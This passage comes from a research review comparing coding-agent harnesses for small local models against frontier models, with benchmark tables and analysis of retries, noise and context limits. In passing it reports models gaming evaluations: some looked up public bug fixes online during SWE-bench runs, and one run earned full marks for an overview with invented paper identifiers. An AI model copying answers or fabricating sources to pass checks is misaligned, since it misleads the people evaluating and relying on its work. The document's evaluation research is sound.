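Wang and Huang's second study compares five harnesses on models of 0.75B, 1.9B, 3.7B and 4.7B. The 3.7B model is IBM's Granite 4.2, and the other three belong to the Qwen3.5 family. Two of the harnesses, OpenCode and goose, are full products designed around large cloud models. Each harness ran 18 tasks with each model, 360 runs in all, on a Windows machine with an 8 GB gaming graphics card. In each task, the model has to produce files, such as a cleaned data set, a small command-line program or a literature overview. A program that doesn't use a model then scores the finished folder from 0 to 1, based on whether files exist, contain certain text or compile. A run that exceeds its time limit scores zero.

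| Model size | Mingbird | pi | goose | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75B | 0.664 | 0.172 | 0.186 | 0.112 | 0.012 |
| 1.9B | 0.593 | 0.409 | 0.372 | 0.295 | 0.029 |
| 3.7B | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.262 | 0.000 | 0.279 |
| 4.7B | 0.968 | 0.893 | 0.718 | 0.632 | 0.150 |

Mingbird has the highest mean at every size, although pi nearly ties it at 3.7B. The 0.75B model in Mingbird scores slightly higher than a model six times its size in OpenCode, but that comparison is fragile because two more sets of Mingbird runs at 0.75B averaged only 0.503 and 0.431. The lead over goose was steadier, at 0.508 the first time and 0.476 in a rerun.

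The other harnesses often produced no files to score. Of the 357 usable runs, 127 ended without any of the required files, including 4 of 70 with Mingbird and 50 of 72 with mini-swe-agent. The harness exited normally in 85 of those 127 runs, so a check based only on exit status would have counted them as complete. mini-swe-agent requires a command in a fixed format in every reply, and most of its runs with the Qwen models ended in a format error.

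Wang and Huang designed Mingbird around its six completion checks and expected them to explain its lead. When they switched off all six, the mean score fell by 0.080 at 0.75B, 0.117 at 1.9B and 0.003 at 3.7B, and rose by 0.004 at 4.7B. None of these changes is distinguishable from zero. Their first study, with three runs per task, had found a clear effect of 0.152 when they disabled five of six checks for a 2B model. The two results are compatible. The second study ran each task only once per setting, and its 95% interval for the checks' effect at 1.9B, from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of 0.30, includes the earlier figure. At that size, three of 18 runs also produced no files when the checks were off, compared with none when they were on. The checks probably help models of around 2B and do very little for the larger ones.

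The rule against repeats seems to matter more for the smallest model. When Wang and Huang removed only the rule that disables a tool after a streak of repeated calls, a 0.75B model's mean score fell by 0.411. Its score fell on twelve tasks and rose on one. On eight tasks the model produced files only with the rule on, and on no task did it produce files only with the rule off. Wang and Huang ran each task once per setting, and rerunning a task with this model changes its score by 0.37 on average, so they warn that the size of the effect is uncertain. But random variation should push tasks in both directions, so it doesn't easily explain the eight-to-none split. Larger models may benefit less from the rule. In the first study, the repeat rules took effect for a 2B model on two tasks designed to provoke loops, but they didn't change its score because it recovered anyway.

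Some of Mingbird's lead comes from the test conditions. The working folder's path contained a space, and small models tended to write Unix commands that failed on that path. Mingbird was the only harness whose prompt described the Windows system. When Wang and Huang left out the tasks where OpenCode hit this error, Mingbird's lead over it at 0.75B barely changed. Doing the same for pi left only seven tasks, too few to tell whether the error explains Mingbird's lead over pi.

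The scores also depend more on whether the right files exist than on whether the work is good. One Mingbird run received full marks for a literature overview in which 22 of the 28 paper identifiers were invented. Two reviewers examined 60 runs that had left files behind, without knowing which harness had produced each one. Of the 34 with perfect scores, both reviewers judged the content wrong in eight. They rated goose slightly above Mingbird, but the difference could be chance. This suggests that Mingbird's strength is getting a small model to produce something, and that its finished work is no better than goose's.

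The little-coder and Mingbird studies were both run by the people who built the winning harness. itayinbarr used a public benchmark, but Wang and Huang also wrote the tasks and the checking program, and their lead shrank on a test they hadn't written. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, a 4B model scored 0.856 in Mingbird, 0.791 in the benchmark's own simple agent and 0.737 in OpenCode. Mingbird's lead over OpenCode was 0.12, compared with 0.41 for the same model on Wang and Huang's own tasks in the first study.

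It is unclear whether a good harness helps less as models grow. On the four smaller models, in order of size, Mingbird led goose by 0.508, 0.221, 0.484 and 0.250, with no clear trend. The 0.484 came from a 3.7B model in a different family, which alone could explain the jump. At 4.7B, both harnesses had perfect scores on eight of the 18 tasks, so there was little room for a lead. With a model of 35.5B total and about 3B active parameters, both averaged about 0.95, which could mean that the harness no longer mattered or that the tasks were too easy. Other research is also divided. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a benchmark in which weaker models were more sensitive to the choice of harness, while Wang and Huang cite a comparison in which the most capable model gained the most on the harder tasks.

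## How much of the coding gap does a better harness close?

Small models scored far higher in little-coder and Mingbird than in rival harnesses, but those tests included no frontier models, so they don't show how much of the gap a harness can close. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested local and frontier models in the same three harnesses on the same coding tasks. On the easier tasks, the most helpful change of harness closed about 40% of a local model's gap, but it replaced a harness that suited the model badly. Switching between the two harnesses that suited it closed about 7%, which could be chance.

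### Three harnesses, the same tasks and a rerun

Liu and Han used each harness as shipped. OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code, unlike the minimal mini-SWE-agent, have tools for reading and editing files and shorten the history when it grows long. Liu and Han ran seven models in all three harnesses. Two are local, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and one is a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

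Liu and Han used the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, except for 8 whose tests need a public web service. They split the rest into a hard set of 45, which annotators had rated at more than an hour of work, and an easier set of 447.

Language models pick tokens partly at random, so the same model in the same harness can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Liu and Han therefore reran many of the pairings with nothing changed to see how much scores vary by chance. A new harness has a visible effect only if it changes scores by more than that.

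Liu and Han also cut the agents off from the internet, because SWE-bench Verified uses old bugs whose real fixes are public on GitHub. In early runs with web access, the Qwen and DeepSeek models fetched the fix in 312 of 439 attempts, or 71%, while the Claude models did so in 4 of 445. The Qwen and DeepSeek attempts that fetched the fix passed 96% of the time, and those that never used the network passed 71% of the time. Liu and Han discarded these runs. Including them would have made the local models look much closer to Opus than they are, because the local models copied answers far more often.

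The table shows the offline results. Where a cell has several numbers, each is from a separate run. Some totals are below 45 because technical faults left fewer tasks to score.

| Task set | Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, tasks solved out of 45 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 11, 10 | 15, 13 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 of 44 | 19 of 43, 20 | 17, 18 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 |
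| Easier, % solved | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6 | 69.7 | 71.5, 70.3 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1 | 78.2 | 79.3 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.4 | 95.1 | 93.1 |

On the hard set, Qwen3.8-27B solved 20 tasks in its best run and Opus solved 36 in its worst. The gap is smaller on the easier set, where Qwen solved 70.1 to 79.3% of tasks and Opus solved 93.1 to 95.1%. Opus's easier-set figures cover only the 391 tasks it completed in all three harnesses, which should be a fair sample because the tasks ran in random order. In Claude Code, Opus completed all 447 tasks and solved 422, or 94.4%, close to the 95.1% in the table.

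### The share of the gap closed

The gap is the frontier model's score minus the local model's score in the same harness. The effect of a better harness can then be written as a fraction:

share of the gap closed = points the local model gains ÷ gap before the change

In OpenCode, Opus solved 93.4% of the easier tasks and Qwen3.8-27B solved 70.1%, a gap of 23.3 points. Moving Qwen to mini-SWE-agent raised its score to 79.3%, a gain of 9.2 points, or 39% of the gap. Opus scored almost the same in both harnesses, so the gap fell to about 14 points. The next table shows the same calculation for three other changes, using the average where a pairing was rerun.

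| Local model | Change of harness | Gap before | Gain | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | OpenCode to mini-SWE-agent | 23.3 | 9.2 | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | OpenCode to Claude Code | 23.3 | 8.1 | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code to mini-SWE-agent | 16.9 | 1.1 | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | OpenCode to mini-SWE-agent | 26.8 | 4.3 | 16% |

How much a better harness helps depends heavily on the current one. Someone who runs Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode can gain a lot by switching, but someone who already uses Claude Code can gain almost nothing.

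The formula counts only the local model's gain because the gap can also shrink when the cloud model scores lower. The gap is 16.9 points in Claude Code and 13.8 in mini-SWE-agent, a reduction of 18%, but two of those three points come from Opus scoring lower in mini-SWE-agent, which doesn't help anyone running the local model.

Easy tasks also make the gap look smaller than it is. Opus solves about 94% of them, so its score has almost no room to rise. On the hard set, the gap between Opus and Qwen3.8-27B is 36 points in Claude Code, 43 in mini-SWE-agent and 50 in OpenCode.

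### Why OpenCode lost tasks with Qwen3.8-27B

OpenCode limits each response to about 32,000 tokens. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes reasons for longer than that, and OpenCode doesn't prompt it to continue after the cut-off. On the easier set, 34 of 447 attempts ended this way and 33 of them failed. In 32, the model had not changed any files. Claude Code also cut off responses in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue, and 69% of those attempts passed.

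These cut-offs seem to explain about half of OpenCode's deficit. When Liu and Han left out the tasks where either harness hit a limit on steps, time or output, mini-SWE-agent's lead shrank from 9.2 points to 4.6. They also reran the 73 affected tasks with a limit four times as high, and OpenCode succeeded in 99 of 146 attempts instead of 86. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the rerun supports this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

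Some of the deficit may be bad luck. Liu and Han reran 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed in this way, without changing anything, and it solved 58.5% of them. Adding Claude Code's prompt to continue raised that to 63.4%, but that increase could be chance. Qwen3.8-27B had only one full run per harness on the easier set, so the 9.2 points probably overstate a lasting advantage. The reruns can't show by how much, because OpenCode might also fail some of the tasks it solved the first time.

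OpenCode did well with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight cloud model. The model solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both of its OpenCode runs, compared with 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent, which gave OpenCode an average lead of 14 percentage points. On the easier set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with that model. Averaged over all seven models, no harness led on the hard set. So mini-SWE-agent is better than OpenCode for Qwen3.8-27B on these tasks, but not for models in general.

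### How much changes when nothing changes

On the hard set, two identical runs typically gave different results on 13% of the tasks, or about 6 of 45. Changing the harness also changed the result on 13% of tasks, and changing the model changed it on 26%. Most of these changes cancel out in the total score, since some tasks go from failed to solved and others from solved to failed.

If a harness is better at particular tasks, it should win the same tasks again when the runs are repeated. Liu and Han checked this with the two Qwen models by comparing pairs of harnesses across two rounds of runs. In 12 cases, only one harness in the pair solved the task in each round. The same harness won both rounds in 5 of those cases and the winner changed in the other 7, about what coin flips would give.

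Noise limits how small a difference the test can detect. On the 45-task hard set, a harness needs a lead of at least six tasks, or 13 points, to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. If two equally good harnesses had different results on six tasks, all six would favour the same harness about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶). With five tasks, this would happen about 6% of the time. On the 445 easier tasks that Liu and Han could score, they would detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five.

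On the hard set, most harness differences for the local models are small enough to be due to chance. The largest is for Qwen3.8-27B, which averaged 8.9 points more in Claude Code than in OpenCode (95% interval 2 to 17 points). The interval excludes zero, but this is one of 21 comparisons on the hard set, and about one in 21 would be expected to exclude zero by chance alone. The two OpenCode runs also differed from each other by three tasks. If the 8.9-point estimate is accurate, the difference would close 18% of a 50-point gap.

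Results were similar for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it solved 19 of 50 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 20 in each of the other two harnesses. All three let a model take many turns, read files and run tests, whereas the lower-scoring harness in the little-coder experiment made one model call per attempt. Much of a harness's value probably comes from this basic loop, so there is less left to gain once every harness has it.

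### Do weaker models gain more?

Weaker models should gain more from a harness if harnesses mostly prevent simple mistakes, because stronger models make fewer of them.

On bug repair, the choice of harness seems to matter little for strong models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, tested three large open-weight models on 642 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and the minimal harness pi. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three.

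Dan and colleagues also divided the variation in outcomes, solved or failed, among its possible causes:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which task it was | 31.7% |
| Which model | 2.65% |
| Which harness | 0.29% |
| Particular pairings of model and harness | 0.36% |
| Everything else, including chance | 65.0% |

The model accounts for nine times as much as the harness, although both shares are tiny. These figures come from three strong models that solved 84% to 98% of the tasks. Adding a local model would raise the model's share, and might also raise the share for pairings of model and harness.

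Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small differences between harnesses. They ran two large models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen solved 48 to 50% and MiniMax 38 to 46%, and switching harnesses changed a model's score by 0 to 8 points. With 50 tasks and one attempt each, only the 8-point difference came close to being distinguishable from chance.

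Weaker models have more to gain from a better harness. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose harnesses on 350 real bug reports in eight programming languages, with three runs for each pairing.

| Model | Best harness | Worst harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 62.8% | 38.5% | 24.3 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 73.1% | 62.9% | 10.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.7% | 71.5% | 10.2 points |

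Qwen 3.6-flash is the weakest of the three models and the closest to a local one. It is probably a hosted version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because Zheng and colleagues cite that model's announcement as their source for it. Much of its 24-point spread comes from the GenericAgent harness, which was the worst for all three models. Without GenericAgent and a harness derived from it, Qwen's spread is about 10 points and the other two models' are about 4 and 6. Hermes Agent was the best harness for all three models, whereas none of Liu and Han's three harnesses was best for every model.

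Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, looked for the same trend across five Qwen and five DeepSeek models, none of them local. On 300 bug-repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 6.00 points with the weakest Qwen model and by 2.67 with the strongest. The 3.33-point difference amounts to ten tasks, which is too few to rule out chance by Liu and Han's estimates. The DeepSeek models didn't follow the trend. OpenCode did little for the early DeepSeek-R1, helped the models in the middle, and made almost no difference to the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% against 33.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that some models are too weak to use a complex harness and others are too strong to need one.

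In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why weaker models gain on this kind of work. They built a harness with interchangeable parts and tested it on Nemotron-3 models of 30B, 120B and 550B and a 128B model from Mistral. When the harness showed the model a written plan on every turn, weaker models kept working long enough to attempt an edit, so they solved more tasks. Stronger models attempted the edit with or without the plan, which mainly saved them from repeating checks afterwards. Ready-made file tools also helped the models that were poor at writing shell commands.

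### Where stronger models gain more

Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern on two benchmarks of open-ended work. In ProgramBench, a model writes a whole program from scratch, with a working copy to test against. In GitTaskBench, a model uses an existing project to carry out a practical task. OpenCode didn't help weaker models more on either benchmark, and on ProgramBench only the newest models consistently gained from it.

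Hu and colleagues ran the two strongest models on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.88 in mini-SWE-agent, 51.68 in OpenCode and 52.33 in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.14, 52.48 and 52.76 in the same three harnesses. If a larger harness raised a strong model's score by nine points but didn't help a local model, the gap between them would grow by nine points.

They also added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to see where the gain came from. File tools raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.57 points. Subagents are extra copies of the model that the harness starts for one part of a job. Adding them raised the score by 5.91 points when their roles suited the task, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, but lowered it when their roles were general, such as designing the architecture. With all the parts together, the score rose by 7.37 points,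 to within 1.5 points of OpenCode's.

Hu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of work to how much each task leaves open. Fixing a bug usually means following a familiar routine and changing a few files, and models may have trained heavily on such tasks. Writing a program means deciding what to explore, what to build first and when to stop, and a harness can organise that work only if the model can follow its guidance.

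Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the idea that weaker models gain more as a prediction, which he published before collecting data. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five cloud models answered them in three harnesses:

- a plain loop like the one in mini-SWE-agent, where the model acts and sees the result
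- a harness with three roles, in which the model plans, acts and then rates its own progress
- a harness that has the model write a complete plan first and then carry it out

Each model tried each question three times. The table lists Anthropic's three models from weakest to strongest and shows the difference between the best and worst harness for each. Starace left out attempts that failed because of a software fault in the connection to Anthropic.

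| Model | Level 1 questions | Level 2 questions (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

The results match the prediction only on the easier questions. Opus answered 56% of the Level 2 questions correctly in the plain loop and 84% with the three roles. At Level 1, Haiku scored lowest, at about 23%, when it had to plan first, so the more elaborate harness made it worse.

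Part of the 28 points may come from the difference in tools, because the plain loop had a web browser where the other two harnesses had a search tool. The strongest models from other companies also gained less than Opus at Level 2 (about 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5), which suggests that the model family matters as well as its strength. Even so, neither Starace's results nor Hu and colleagues' support the hope that a harness will always help the weaker model more.

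### Small models can change places

Which small model looks best can depend on the harness. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses*, tested four mixture-of-experts models, all small enough for a personal computer, in five harnesses on 413 bug reports. The table gives the number solved. SWE-agent is a larger relative of mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Codex | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | DeepSeek's harness |
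|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 61 | 67 | 63 | 102 | 101 |
| Nemotron-Nano-3-30B | 14 | 14 | 89 | 79 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66 | 20 | 2 | 59 | 40 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 66 | 57 | 94 | 49 | 61 |

gpt-oss-20b solved 2 issues in mini-SWE-agent and 66 in Codex, a difference of more than 15 percentage points. Nemotron beat Qwen in mini-SWE-agent, 88 to 62 on the issues that Zarzycki could score for both, and lost to it in SWE-agent, 79 to 101. Someone choosing a local model from either harness's results would pick a different one.

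The causes differ by model and harness. mini-SWE-agent accepts a command only in the visible part of a reply, and gpt-oss-20b sometimes wrote its reasoning and left the visible part empty, so nothing ran. Codex's instructions were to edit files with a tool that most runs didn't offer. After the first rejected call, gpt-oss-20b tried the missing tool again in 91.5% of cases. Qwen did so in 7.7%, since it usually found another way to edit. Gemma acted on every issue in both mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent, but it produced a patch to grade for 345 issues in mini-SWE-agent and 195 in SWE-agent. The patches were about equally good, so most of its advantage in mini-SWE-agent came from producing more of them.

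A model can also score about the same in two harnesses while solving different issues. Qwen solved 100 issues in DeepSeek's harness and 101 in SWE-agent, but it solved only 63 in both. Together, the 20 pairings solved 199 of the 413 issues, nearly twice as many as the best single pairing. Running all 20 wouldn't be enough to reach that number, because the user would still have to work out which patch was right.

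Zarzycki kept one run per issue for each pairing of model and harness, and about one run in eight was a replacement, usually for a failed one. Some of the models and harnesses also ran at different times and on different services. Identical runs can disagree on 13% of tasks, so chance must account for part of the 75-issue gap between Qwen's two results, but it can't explain 2 against 66. The choice of harness matters a great deal when the model can't operate the harness, which is more common with small models.

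Model settings also affect the results. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the hard set, the number of attempts it solved in mini-SWE-agent fell from 28 of 90 to 18. In Claude Code the number barely changed, from 21 of 90 to 22 of 87.

### Less room on a personal computer

Liu and Han ran the local models on servers, at 16 bits per parameter and with a context window of 131,000 tokens. On a 24 GB card, Qwen3.8-27B has to run at about 4 bits, with room for a context of roughly 57,000 tokens. It would probably solve fewer tasks at the lower precision, so the gap to Opus would be larger than the table shows.

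A smaller window could also make the choice of harness more important. Even with 131,000 tokens, mini-SWE-agent's history outgrew the window on 11 of the 45 hard tasks with Qwen3.8-27B. The other harnesses also failed most of those tasks, solving only 3. Claude Code and OpenCode shortened the history at about 78,000 tokens, more than the card can hold, so a user would have to lower that setting.

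Fan and colleagues tested their harness with context windows limited to 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens. Shortening the history helped most with the smallest windows, mainly by preventing tasks from ending early for lack of space. The best method first replaced old tool results with short notes, and asked the model for a summary only if that wasn't enough.

In contrast, Hu and colleagues found that shortening the history lowered Qwen3.7-Max's ProgramBench score by 4.86 points. Their harness had a budget of 350,000 tokens, so it had much less need to remove text, and the removed text may have included requirements the model needed later. A local model is usually better off losing some detail than running out of context.

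### Why published harness effects look larger

Many of the large harness effects that have been reported are partly due to other factors, such as the adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark. Zheng and colleagues ran the same model, GLM 5.1, in the same harness, OpenClaw, with two adapters. With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text format with exact line numbers. The benchmark couldn't apply 69.1% of these patches, and the model solved 19.3% of the tasks. The full adapter let the model edit the files and generated the patch from those edits, and the model solved 71.2%.

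Smaller faults of this kind are easy to miss. OpenCode downloads its search program the first time it runs, and the download fails without internet access. Liu and Han installed the program in advance, and without that step Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower on the hard set. The loss comes from testing OpenCode offline, though it would look like a weakness in OpenCode's design.

Single runs are another cause. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points even when the model's randomness was minimized. If seven equally good harnesses each got one run, and chance moved each score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best would beat the worst by about 4 points on average. Zhipu AI advertises a smaller gain for its own harness, 2.4 points over Claude Code.

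A significance test on one run doesn't fully solve this. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the easier set, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 points apart. In the second run, OpenCode had a statistically significant lead of 3.4 points. Over both runs combined, its lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Leaked answers also distort comparisons, and can widen or narrow the gap. In Liu and Han's early runs, web access favoured the Qwen and DeepSeek models over Claude. Zheng and colleagues found that the project files given to the agent still contained the later fix in their history. Removing it lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8.0 points and Qwen 3.6-flash's by only 2.0. Dan and colleagues report that a frontier model copied published solutions for 351 of the tasks it solved, and that only 237 of those results held up once they blocked GitHub. A harness that offers web search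 can therefore beat one that doesn't simply because it lets the model look up the answer.

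## Can retries and longer reasoning carry a small model through long tasks?

One early mistake can spoil a long task, so a model that is slightly less reliable at each step falls much further behind as tasks get longer. Retries can recover most of that loss if something detects each mistake early. But mistakes often aren't caught early, and local models still score far below frontier models on the long command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench.

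### How small differences in reliability grow

Suppose a task has n steps, all of them must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p whatever happened before. The probabilities multiply:

chance of finishing the task = pⁿ

The model in Zambelli's example gets 95% of its steps right, so its chance of finishing a 50-step task is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. A model that gets 99% of its steps right finishes 61% of such tasks. A 4-point difference in accuracy per step becomes a 53-point difference over the whole task.

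The formula also gives the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, ln 2 ÷ (−ln p) steps. That is about 14 steps at 95% per-step accuracy and 69 at 99%, so a model that makes five times as many mistakes can handle tasks about a fifth as long.

### What a retry is worth

Now suppose that a check catches every failed step and the harness allows one retry. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens with probability (1−p)²:

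chance that a step succeeds = 1 − (1−p)²

At p = 0.95 this is 0.9975, and 0.9975⁵⁰ is about 0.88. One retry per step raises the weaker model from 8% to 88% and the stronger one from 61% to 99.5%, so the gap between them shrinks from 53 points to about 11. This is the best argument for running a small model in a loop, and the retries add little compute because the weaker model needs one on only one step in twenty.

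Gai, Block and Risteski (*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, 2026) tested something close to this ideal case. They trained a tiny three-layer model to solve arithmetic expressions with 20 operations, one operation at a time. At each step, the harness drew 16 candidates, used an exact checker to look for a correct one, and backed up if all 16 were wrong. With the harness, accuracy stayed high even for models trained to write only the first few steps, which did far worse without it. But a checker that can determine the correct next step could do the arithmetic itself, and few real tasks come with such a checker.

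### When a retry doesn't help

The 88% figure assumes that a check exists, that it catches every error, and that the two attempts are independent. The table shows how the 95% model does if either of the last two assumptions fails.

| Condition | Chance per step | Chance over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 95% | 8% |
| One retry, perfect check, independent attempts | 99.75% | 88% |
| Check catches only 80% of failures | 98.8% | 55% |
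| Second attempt works only half the time | 97.5% | 28% |

Second attempts succeed less often than first ones. In little-coder, a second attempt raised the 9B model's score on the Aider exercises from 37.6% to 45.56%, so the model solved only about 13% of the exercises it had failed the first time. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 37.6% of those and finished with 61%. The most likely reason is that the remaining exercises were harder. According to itayinbarr, the retry added 13.5 points in C++ and 5.3 in Java.

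Even dozens of retries can leave many questions unsolved. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b 64 attempts at each of 100 chemistry questions that asked for the starting materials of a reaction. The model worked in a harness that a coding agent had improved through repeated rewrites, but it never solved 68 of the questions. If it had even a 5% chance of solving a question on each attempt, it would fail all 64 independent attempts only about 4% of the time. Most of the 68 were therefore probably beyond the model's ability, and more attempts wouldn't have helped.

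Tests also miss faults. Dan and colleagues reviewed the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and found 34 whose tests left part of the change unchecked or checked incidental details. In one task, a new cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed. In another 141 tasks, the tests required names, files or behaviour that were not in the instructions. A harness that relied on those tests would have sent the model back to fix work that followed the instructions.

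A report, plan or summary may have no test for the harness to run. The harness can ask the model to review its own work, but the model has the same gaps when it reviews as when it writes. A program that checks only the form can miss invented sources, as Wang and Huang's program did.

### Three ways to spend more computation

A retry is one way to use more computation on an answer instead of using a larger model. Charlie Snell and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that extra computation at answer time can improve reasoning more than extra parameters. Kim and colleagues cite the paper for the qualification that the best way to use the computation depends on how hard the task is.

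The simplest approach is longer reasoning, which doubled Qwen3.8-27B's score on the Artificial Analysis index. In Gai and colleagues' arithmetic test, a model trained to write out at least 19 of the 20 steps did as well alone as the short-reasoning models did with the checker. Reasoning can also run too long. In *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency*, a version of Qwen3.6-27B with extra training on reasoning was better at breaking down and checking some tasks, but it was also more likely to explore too much and run out of time when it wasn't making progress. The original model had the best score in the pi harness.

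Another way is to produce several attempts and select one. Kim and colleagues measured the most that selection could gain by counting a question as solved if any attempt was right. On a test that asks for the criminal charges in a legal case, gpt-oss-20b in its rewritten harness beat OpenAI's 120B open-weight model in an ordinary harness by 16 points on a single attempt. The larger model was ahead from about the eleventh attempt, and after 64 attempts it had solved 60% of the cases and the smaller model 56%. The rewritten harness mostly made the small model more consistent on cases it could already solve. With that harness, the small model solved seven cases it had never solved before, but no longer solved four that it had.

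Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern on HotpotQA, a test whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. With 128 attempts, Qwen3-8B in its rewritten harnesses did about as well as Qwen3-32B on the easy questions but solved 71 to 73% of the hard ones, compared with 78% for the larger model. The percentages suggest there were only 41 hard questions, so the difference may be two or three questions. However, all 40 harnesses that the coding agent produced in one run scored below the larger model on the hard set. Reaching these scores in practice would also require a way to recognise the right answer among 128 attempts. Tests can sometimes do that for code, but Zarzycki's 20 pairings, which together solved nearly twice as many issues as the best one, still left the problem of choosing the right solution for each issue.

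A model can also merge its attempts instead of selecting one. Gai and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B write 64 solutions to each competition maths problem, then combine them in groups of four until one remained, for 85 calls in all. Accuracy rose from about 31% to 43.6%. A 4B model, about 2.4 times the size, did slightly better in a single pass after they trained it on transcripts of this process. Stronger small models may gain less from merging. QED-Nano, a 4B model built for olympiad proofs, showed no detectable gain with up to seven calls and a clear gain only with 40.

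The remaining way is repair, in which the model runs its work, reads what went wrong and changes it. Repair has an advantage over a fresh attempt because the model has new information. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a HotpotQA question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness searched twice with the same question and never found the article on the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. The rewritten harness used the name it had just found as its second search, reached the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

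In coding, this information usually comes from tests. In Dan and colleagues' runs with three large open-weight models, the odds of solving the task were roughly twice as high when the model ran a test after its last edit, after controlling for the harness, the programming language and the length of the run. Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance to 67%. The test may not account for the whole difference, because a model that is close to a solution has more reason to run one last test.

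### What a loop can compute that one call cannot

Gai and colleagues also proved that a loop can solve problems that a single call can't. Their example is route-finding. Given a map of one-way roads between N towns, is there any route from the start to the destination? A harness can settle this by asking the model very simple questions:

1. The harness marks the starting town as reached.
2. It takes a reached town that it hasn't examined yet and asks the model, for every other town, whether a direct road leads there.
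3. It marks each town for which the answer is yes.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has examined every reached town, then checks whether the destination has a mark.

Each call only looks up one road. For N towns, the harness makes at most N² calls, or a million for 1,000 towns, and stores one mark per town.

When a model answers from the whole map in a single call without reasoning, its fixed number of layers limits it to a fixed number of computation steps, however large the map is. Assuming the widely believed conjecture NL ⊄ TC⁰, Gai and colleagues prove that no such model can be right about every map, even with a short stretch of reasoning. The conjecture is that circuits of fixed depth can't solve every problem that a machine with very little memory could solve if it always guessed right. Route-finding is among the hardest of those problems.

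"Short" means that the reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For a map of 1,000 towns, that is a fixed multiple of 20 tokens. Reasoning this short adds no power, because so few different texts of that length exist that a fixed-depth circuit could check them all at the same time. The limit in the proof doesn't apply to reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens. It does apply to a large model that answers without much reasoning, so the result is a reason to prefer loops over single calls, but not small models over large ones.

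*Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a model with a finite context window is equivalent to a finite state machine. Such a model can be in only a limited number of states, so it can't keep track of a task of unlimited length. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) shows that adding memory, simple tools and a loop removes this limit, so the resulting agent can, in principle, carry out any computation.

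An essay from Latent Space, a newsletter about AI engineering, argues instead that a loop only amplifies what a model can already do, and that below some level of skill it amplifies errors. The essay's example is AutoGPT, a 2023 program that gave early models full autonomy. The two views are compatible because the proofs assume that every step is correct. If a model gets one road in a million wrong, a search that makes a million calls has only a 37% chance of avoiding a mistake.

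### Local models on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench shows how local models do on long tasks. One task is to train a text classifier on Yelp reviews. The classifier must take up less than 150 MB and reach 62% accuracy on reviews it hasn't seen. A model gets credit for a task only if its work passes every test.

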